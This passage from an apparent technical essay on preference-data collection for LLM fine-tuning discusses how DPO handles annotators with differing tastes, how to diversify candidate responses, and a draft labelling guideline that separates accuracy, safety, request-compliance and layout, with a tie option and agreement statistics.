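Such biases persist as preference data grows, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, so collecting more labels won't help. But collapse isn't inevitable, since some models in that paper were too varied.

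### Pooling annotators who differ

Pooling labels from annotators with different tastes into one anonymous dataset can favour a response that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. Borda count is a poor measure of how much people care, because a strong preference and an overwhelming one both produce a win nearly every time.

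Their example has three equally common types of annotator, who give these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| Annotator | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward. But types A and C mildly prefer medium to short, and types B and C mildly prefer medium to long, so under the Bradley-Terry model medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes each length equally often, DPO's optimum has about 36% medium summaries, more than short or long ones. A model that maximised average reward with the same $\beta$ would write them about 2% of the time. Similarly, if some annotators want plain prose and others want full headings and lists, the pooled data could favour a lightly formatted compromise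 for everyone.

The result also depends on which alternatives the annotators see. In another example from the paper, raising a third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, and no amount of data corrects this.

Shirali and colleagues prove that a developer can't recover the average reward from labels that aren't linked to annotators. But if the developer can link each label to another from the same annotator, an approximate correction to DPO becomes possible. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each annotator takes little effort and leaves this option open, even if the developer has no immediate use for it.

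### Giving annotators something to choose between

Annotators cannot express a preference for plain prose if both responses have headings, whatever guidelines they follow. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) demonstrates the same problem for values. In one example, a user is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others would want a secular one, but the labels will never show this if the model only writes secular replies.

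In a survey, 15,000 people in five countries chose between responses that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models covered a range of values that matched only 41% of people's preferences. Sampling at a high temperature didn't solve the problem. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained a response with traditional rather than secular values.

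The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. They then fine-tuned models to favour particular values, using several methods including DPO. Models trained on the varied candidates beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons, while those trained on ordinary samples won little more often than chance. Prompting one model for variety also produced a better set of candidates than ordinary sampling from 21 models. The same language model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the varied data made the preferences learnable, but not that users were happier.

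Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. For the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among four responses, three deliberately varied and one ordinary. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, whereas Anthropic's early dataset has one annotator per prompt.

The candidates varied in values, and the paper doesn't test layout. A developer could try the same approach by asking a model for four responses with different layouts that all suit the request. Another option is to ask for several responses with a probability for each, as in *Verbalized Sampling*. That method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was with direct prompting, but this too was diversity in meaning rather than layout. Neither method has been tested for whether it gives annotators a useful choice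 of layouts.

### A sample guideline

This draft is strict about accuracy, safety and compliance with the request, and leaves layout to the request:

> For questions 1 to 5, answer "first", "second" or "tie".
>
> 1. **Accuracy.** Which response has fewer or less serious factual errors? Look up any claim you are unsure about.
> 2. **Safety.** Which response is less likely to cause harm?
> 3. **Request.** Which response better does what the user asked for? If the user asked for a particular layout or length, judge that here.
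> 4. **Layout.** If the user didn't ask for a layout, which one suits this request better? Headings, lists and bold text are neither good nor bad in themselves. Numbered steps suit a soup recipe but not a condolence note. If both layouts are suitable, answer "tie".
> 5. **Overall.** Base your answer on questions 1 to 3. A serious error or safety problem outweighs everything else. If the responses are level on those questions, use question 4, but only if one layout would make the response harder to read. Otherwise, answer "tie".
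> 6. **Reason.** Write the number of the question that decided your overall answer.

The last question is based on an idea from *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), which recommends recording the guideline behind each label because that link otherwise gets lost. The developer can use the answers to find every pair where layout decided the choice, and check whether annotators preferred lists for recipes but rejected them for personal messages.

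Pairs with an overall tie don't go into DPO or SimPO training, since both losses need a chosen response. Without a tie option, an annotator who sees no real difference between two responses still has to pick one, and a slight preference for bullet points would then count as much as a factual error.

The developer should calculate agreement separately for each question:

| Question | What low agreement suggests | What to do |
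|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Missed errors or poor sources | Retrain annotators or add expert checks |
| Safety | Unclear boundaries | Add rules and examples |
| Request | Careless reading or an ambiguous request | Clarify the rule, or set the prompt aside |
| Layout | Careless reading or different tastes | Keep the individual answers and compare them by annotator and type of request |

Adding a tie option changes kappa even if raw agreement stays the same. If annotators answer "first" 40% of the time, "second" 40% and "tie" 20%, chance agreement is 36% instead of 50%. The same 68% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.50 instead of 0.36. A developer who switches to this guideline can't compare the new kappa directly with the old one.

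Nobody has tested this draft. None of the studies above labeled the same set of pairs with and without a format rule and compared the output layouts of models trained on each version. That experiment would be fairly cheap and worth running with SimPO as well as DPO.

### Objections and replies

This approach costs more because six answers take longer than one and measuring agreement requires several annotators per pair. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. If the longer form doubles the time per pair, the same budget covers half as many pairs. To save money, a project could use the full form and several annotators on a random sample of pairs. On the other pairs, it could ask only for the overall answer and the reason. The sample would show whether layout is influencing the overall labels.

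A reward model might also find contested pairs without extra annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. Their best versions separated contested pairs from the rest with an AUC of about 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models scored slightly below chance, which is 0.5. Even the best versions are too weak to replace human checks.

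Letting annotators choose the layout they prefer probably makes the labels noisier, but random disagreement affects training differently from a uniform rule. Suppose plain paragraphs are better for condolence notes, and annotators choose them over bullets in 70% of mixed pairs. The other 30% weaken the signal, but the data still favours plain paragraphs. Under a rule to "prefer structured answers", annotators would agree perfectly and the data would favour bullets every time. If annotators split evenly on layout, the mixed pairs give DPO no overall push towards either format, which is reasonable when both are acceptable.

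Noise in judgments about layout is a more serious problem if it affects the overall label. The draft is meant to limit this by letting layout decide the label only when the other questions don't. If the reasons annotators give show that layout often decides the label anyway, the developer can rewrite both responses into one format before annotators compare them.

Quality control is also harder without a format rule. A rule gives every mixed pair a known answer, so a supervisor can quickly spot a careless annotator. When layout has no right answer, an annotator who makes unusual choices may be careless or may just have unusual taste. Supervisors can still include test pairs with known answers in the questions on accuracy, safety and compliance, and an annotator who fails those is probably careless about layout as well. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues also used a training phase,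 attention tests and human checks of the annotators' written explanations, none of which requires annotators to share a taste.

If a company needs a house style, such as support replies that open with a case number, the developer can state the layout in the prompt, so that annotators judge it under question 3. The rule then stays strict for those replies without teaching the model to use the same layout for a condolence note.
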